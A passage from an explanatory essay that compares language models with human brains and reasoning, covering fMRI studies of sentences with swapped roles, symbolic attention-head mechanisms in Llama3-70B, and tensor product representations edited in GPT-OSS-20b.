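The results changed when Fodor and colleagues used only the 918 sentence pairs from groups that share many words. A model that averages the meanings of the words correlated with the brain at −0.204, and the transformers averaged −0.045. The correlations were negative because these models treated sentences with swapped roles as very similar, while people's brain responses to them differed more. A model that sorts the words by role, such as who acts and what is acted on, had the highest correlation, though it was still weak at 0.070. The researchers had predicted the order of these three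 results before the experiment.

At least one language model, GPT-4, can tell who brought whom when asked. It assigned the roles for the model that did best. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar two sentences were, its ratings for the 918 pairs correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other method. The transformers' internal summaries of a sentence failed to show who brought whom, but several of them were averages over all the tokens, which could hide the distinction.

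Other people's ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain data for the 918 pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest that rating pairs side by side differs too much from reading one sentence at a time. Whatever the reason, if people's own judgments of meaning do not match this brain measure, a model's failure to match it is weak evidence that the model understands sentences differently from people. The journal eLife, assessing an earlier version of the paper, *When word order matters* (2025), called the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled.

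### Logic problems in the scanner

The brain seems to separate reading from reasoning. Arthur notes that the language network, in the left frontal and temporal areas, is distinct from a network that supports many kinds of demanding tasks. He also cites a 2026 study of people with aphasia, by Hope Kean and colleagues, which suggests that logical reasoning does not depend on natural language. A model could therefore match the brain poorly in the language network but well in regions for reasoning.

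In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao and colleagues (2026) at Peking and Tsinghua universities compared language models with fMRI recordings of people solving deductive problems and found the two partially aligned. They measured how well a model's internal activity predicts the brain's, rather than correlating two tables. According to the news site Finance.ua, they tested ten models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. They also used the brain recordings to adjust the models' activity during logical tasks. This raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points in some experiments.

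This result is compatible with the one about swapped roles, because the tasks, brain regions and measures were all different. But it doesn't show that models and people take the same steps, because model activity can predict brain activity if both vary with the length or difficulty of a problem. The improvement in accuracy is more interesting, since it suggests that the brain data contain something useful to the models. This improvement would support a shared process if recordings from the relevant problems helped much more than recordings from unrelated ones.

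### A mechanism for following a pattern

Researchers can learn more about a model's procedure by looking for the mechanism itself. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this for a very simple rule in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama3-70B problems such as "cup rain cup, lamp dog lamp, tree shoe", where the next word is "tree". The third word repeats the first in this pattern, called ABA, and the second in the other pattern they used, ABB. They picked the words at random so that the model could not rely on familiar associations. It got 95% of the problems right.

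Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words in each example. At the second "cup", their output mainly represents that this word repeats the first one, and contains little about which word it is.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the completed examples to predict the role of the next word, here A.
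3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word that has role A in the unfinished example, and the model outputs "tree".

To test this, the researchers compared prompts in which the same word has different roles. "Cup rain cup" and "rain cup cup" both end in "cup", but it repeats the first word in one prompt and the second word in the other. When they copied the first two groups' outputs from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt, the model's preference shifted from "tree" towards "shoe". As they removed more heads from any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all the heads were gone.

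Yang and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, but their design avoids the problem with the three sentences. Each word appears in both roles, so a table based on roles differs from one based on words. The outputs of the first two groups of heads mostly matched the role table, and those of the retrieval heads matched the word table. But the first two groups kept some information about the words, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates symbols.

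Højer's argument about statistical patterns left open the possibility that a network trained to match regularities could develop a general rule. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) followed how such a rule develops by training small networks from scratch on a similar task. Networks that saw few words and few rules first solved the task with simple statistics, and developed the symbolic mechanism only after further training. A researcher who examined one of these networks early in training would have described a different procedure from a researcher who examined it later.

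The symbolic induction heads also connect this work to the EEG study. Yang and colleagues found that a head's symbolic induction score correlated at 0.82 with its score on a measure similar to the EEG study's patching score. The heads that mattered most for completing AAABAAA may therefore be the kind that handle abstract roles. If so, the part of the model that most resembles rule-following is different from the part that most resembles the EEG signal. This is only a plausible inference, because the two studies used different patterns and different versions of Llama.

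### Words and roles in one list of numbers

Yang and colleagues studied one small rule. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked more generally how a network keeps track of what goes where. A network represents text as vectors, or lists of numbers. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1). If the network simply added the two, it would get (4, 3) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" and lose the difference in meaning.

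In 1987 Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed a solution called a tensor product representation. Each role also has a vector, and we multiply every number for a word by every number for its role. If the subject is (1, 0) and the object is (0, 1), then leaving out the verb:

- "Cats" as subject gives (1, 2, 0, 0), and "dogs" as object gives (0, 0, 3, 1). The sum is (1, 2, 3, 1).
- "Dogs" as subject gives (3, 1, 0, 0), and "cats" as object gives (0, 0, 1, 2). The sum is (3, 1, 1, 2).

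The general formula is E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where fᵢ is the vector for an element, rᵢ is the vector for its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and Σ means adding the results. W and b transform the total into the form the network uses, which can make the structure impossible to see in the raw numbers.

McCoy and colleagues fitted formulas of this kind to several networks. In the most demanding test, they replaced GPT-OSS-20b's vectors for the input with vectors from the formula and let the model answer. They did this for six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar. The model remained almost as accurate as before. The largest drop, in arithmetic, averaged 2.36 percentage points.

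They could also edit one element at a time. For −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. They subtracted the vector for the 3 in its role and added the vector for an 8. If the edit worked, the model would answer −34, as though the problem had contained an 8 instead of the 3. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

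The successful edits are good evidence that the model uses this structure, but some edits fail, and McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that networks approach symbol systems without fully becoming them. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares the structure to a pointillist painting, in which a viewer sees a pattern only after stepping back from the dots.

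The formula describes how a model represents a problem, but not how the model solves it. A model could represent every number in −2 + 3 × −4 in its proper place and then multiply by any of several methods. McCoy and colleagues say they have not explained how networks produce these vectors or what later parts of the network do with them. They also had to propose the roles themselves, so their success shows that one set of roles works but does not rule out others.

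Their results help explain the poor match for sentences with swapped roles. They found that the vector a model computes at the full stop after a sentence reflected word order better than grammatical roles. But when GPT-OSS had to rewrite a sentence, edits that followed grammatical structure worked, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. A model may therefore use roles for a task without making them prominent in a general summary of the sentence.

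### If people use such rules, and if they do not

Psychologists have also used patterns like ABA to study people. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on them, and some researchers took the results as evidence that human minds process symbols. Llama3-70B learned something like symbols without having them built in, which weakens the argument that infants must be born with them. But language models learn from far more language than a child hears, so infants may still need something built in. The model's mechanism is one possible explanation of what people do, but finding it in a model does not show that people have it.

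If people follow mental rules, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think, Yang and colleagues have found a real similarity, because the model and the person both track roles regardless of which words fill them. They might still go through different steps, since nobody has shown that people, like the model, first mark each word's role, then predict a role and then retrieve a word.

If people instead reason by imagining particular situations, as Johnson-Laird thinks, the same attention heads are evidence of a difference between the model and people. Ben could accept everything Yang and colleagues report and still say that the model follows a general rule where a person would not. Evidence that a model reasons well can therefore also be evidence that it does not reason like a human.

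McCoy's findings depend less on which account of human reasoning is right. To reason about a dog chasing a cat, people have to keep track of which animal is doing the chasing, whether they imagine the scene or follow a rule. The fMRI results on swapped roles give some reason to think that the brain binds words to roles, and if it does, models resemble it in this broad respect. But McCoy and colleagues say that only brain recordings could show whether the brain uses tensor products, and that their own results do not support strong claims about the brain.

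Yang and colleagues suggest that the subject of a problem may affect the model's reasoning because its symbols retain traces of particular words, and that human brains may process symbols in a similarly approximate way. Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside models for the source of their similarity to people, using their everyday scenes about soup and paintings. They found some units that represent abstract structure and others that represent specific content. When they disturbed the units, they found that the content units were disproportionately responsible for the models' match with people on these scenes, while the more rule-like structure units contributed less.

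### What ablation can refute

Ablation can refute claims about what a model needs. Suppose Ana says that the model completes AAABAAA by relying on the heads that attend most to the odd one out, because people look there too. Her claim is probably false, since removing those heads did less harm than removing random ones. She could still say that the model uses the odd one out in some other way, since some of the heads with high patching scores also attend to it. Ben might say that the model completes ABA patterns without tracking roles. The effect of removing the symbol abstraction heads is strong evidence against his claim.

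Testing whether a model works as people do also requires evidence about people, and researchers cannot remove parts of a healthy person's brain. Brain damage provides a rough substitute. If people with severe aphasia can still reason logically, then people do not need their language system for logic. Researchers could look for the units a model needs for language, switch them off, and give it logic problems in symbols. If its logic failed along with its language, the model would differ from people in this respect, even though nobody knows exactly how people solve such problems.

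Most claims about steps have no comparable human result. Ana may say that people complete ABA patterns in the three stages that Yang and colleagues found in Llama, and Ben may say that people just notice the repetition. They already agree about Llama, so settling their disagreement requires experiments on people rather than more ablation of Llama.
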